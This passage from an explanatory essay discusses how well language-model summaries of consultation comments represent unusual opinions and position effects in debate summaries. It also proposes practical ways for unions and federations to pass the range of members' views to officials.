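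The researchers took two of the questions, collected 1,000 new opinions on each, and asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the other respondents. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used an automatic method to find unusual opinions in all ten original sets. The average gap for these opinions was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for groups chosen at random, and was similar for every model.

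Converted back to the five-point scale that people used, the gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points and the gap of 0.08 is about 0.6. The first is noticeable but small, and the second could be the difference between a person who feels fairly represented and one who isn't sure.

A summary can be fair and still show a gap. If 95 people support a rule and five oppose it for five different reasons, a short summary that gives everybody equal space will have little room for each of those reasons. The judging model may also be less accurate for opinions unlike those it learned from. But a summary is most useful to an official when it contains something she wouldn't have guessed, and she is most likely to find that in unusual opinions.

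The summaries' average scores rose as the number of comments grew from ten to about 100, then levelled off. Giving a model all the comments at once therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use them well.

The evidence on whether the order of comments matters is mixed. Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to order as a risk in their abstract, but when they tested two models on up to 1,000 comments, they found no consistent advantage for any position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that in summaries of debates, all the models except GPT-5 favoured people who spoke early or late over those in the middle. Speeches are longer than survey comments, which may partly explain the difference.

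Prompting the models differently had no significant effect on this bias. Hierarchical summarising, in which a model summarises parts of the debate and then combines the summaries, reduced it, and two levels worked more consistently than one. So an extra stage of aggregation can help when a model would otherwise skip the middle of the debate. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

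### Passing on the spread of views

Better summaries could let an umbrella organisation send officials a range of its members' views as well as its official position. The secretariat could ask a model to list each position with the reasons for it, the number of members behind it and a quoted reply. Staff could check the list in an afternoon. *Habermolt* also points to a method by Fish and colleagues that selects several statements instead of one and guarantees that they represent people's written opinions proportionally.

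The secretariat could check the summary by sending it to everyone who replied and asking how well it reflects their view. It should report the lowest scores as well as the average. If 90 people give the summary 4.5 out of 5 and 10 give it 2, the average is still 4.25, which hides the low scores from people whose views the summary had already missed.

Officials could do the same with their own consultations and publish the instructions they gave the model. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI*, when the state used language models to analyse ideas from its employees, staff gave up on ranking the ideas and reported themes instead. They also kept a record of every prompt and model version so that others could audit them later.

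Summaries of summaries need particular care because they can leave out points that many people made. Suppose 50 unions each receive 200 replies about AI at work, and ten people in each union mention that shift-scheduling software ignores nursery opening hours. If every union's summary leaves out points made by fewer than 10% of people, the federation hears nothing about nurseries, even though 500 people raised the subject. The unions could avoid this by passing on the full replies without names, or at least a count of every point.

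A summary can't include the views of members that never replied. A model could guess them, much as the Habermas Machine predicts participants' rankings, but those participants can correct a bad prediction in the next round, and silent members won't. A secretariat might use the guesses to decide whom to phone, but including them in the totals would be another way of counting silence as consent.

The larger obstacle is that federations are reluctant to publish disagreements among their members, and cheaper summaries won't change that. Officials could help by making clear that they will still meet with federations whose members disagree.
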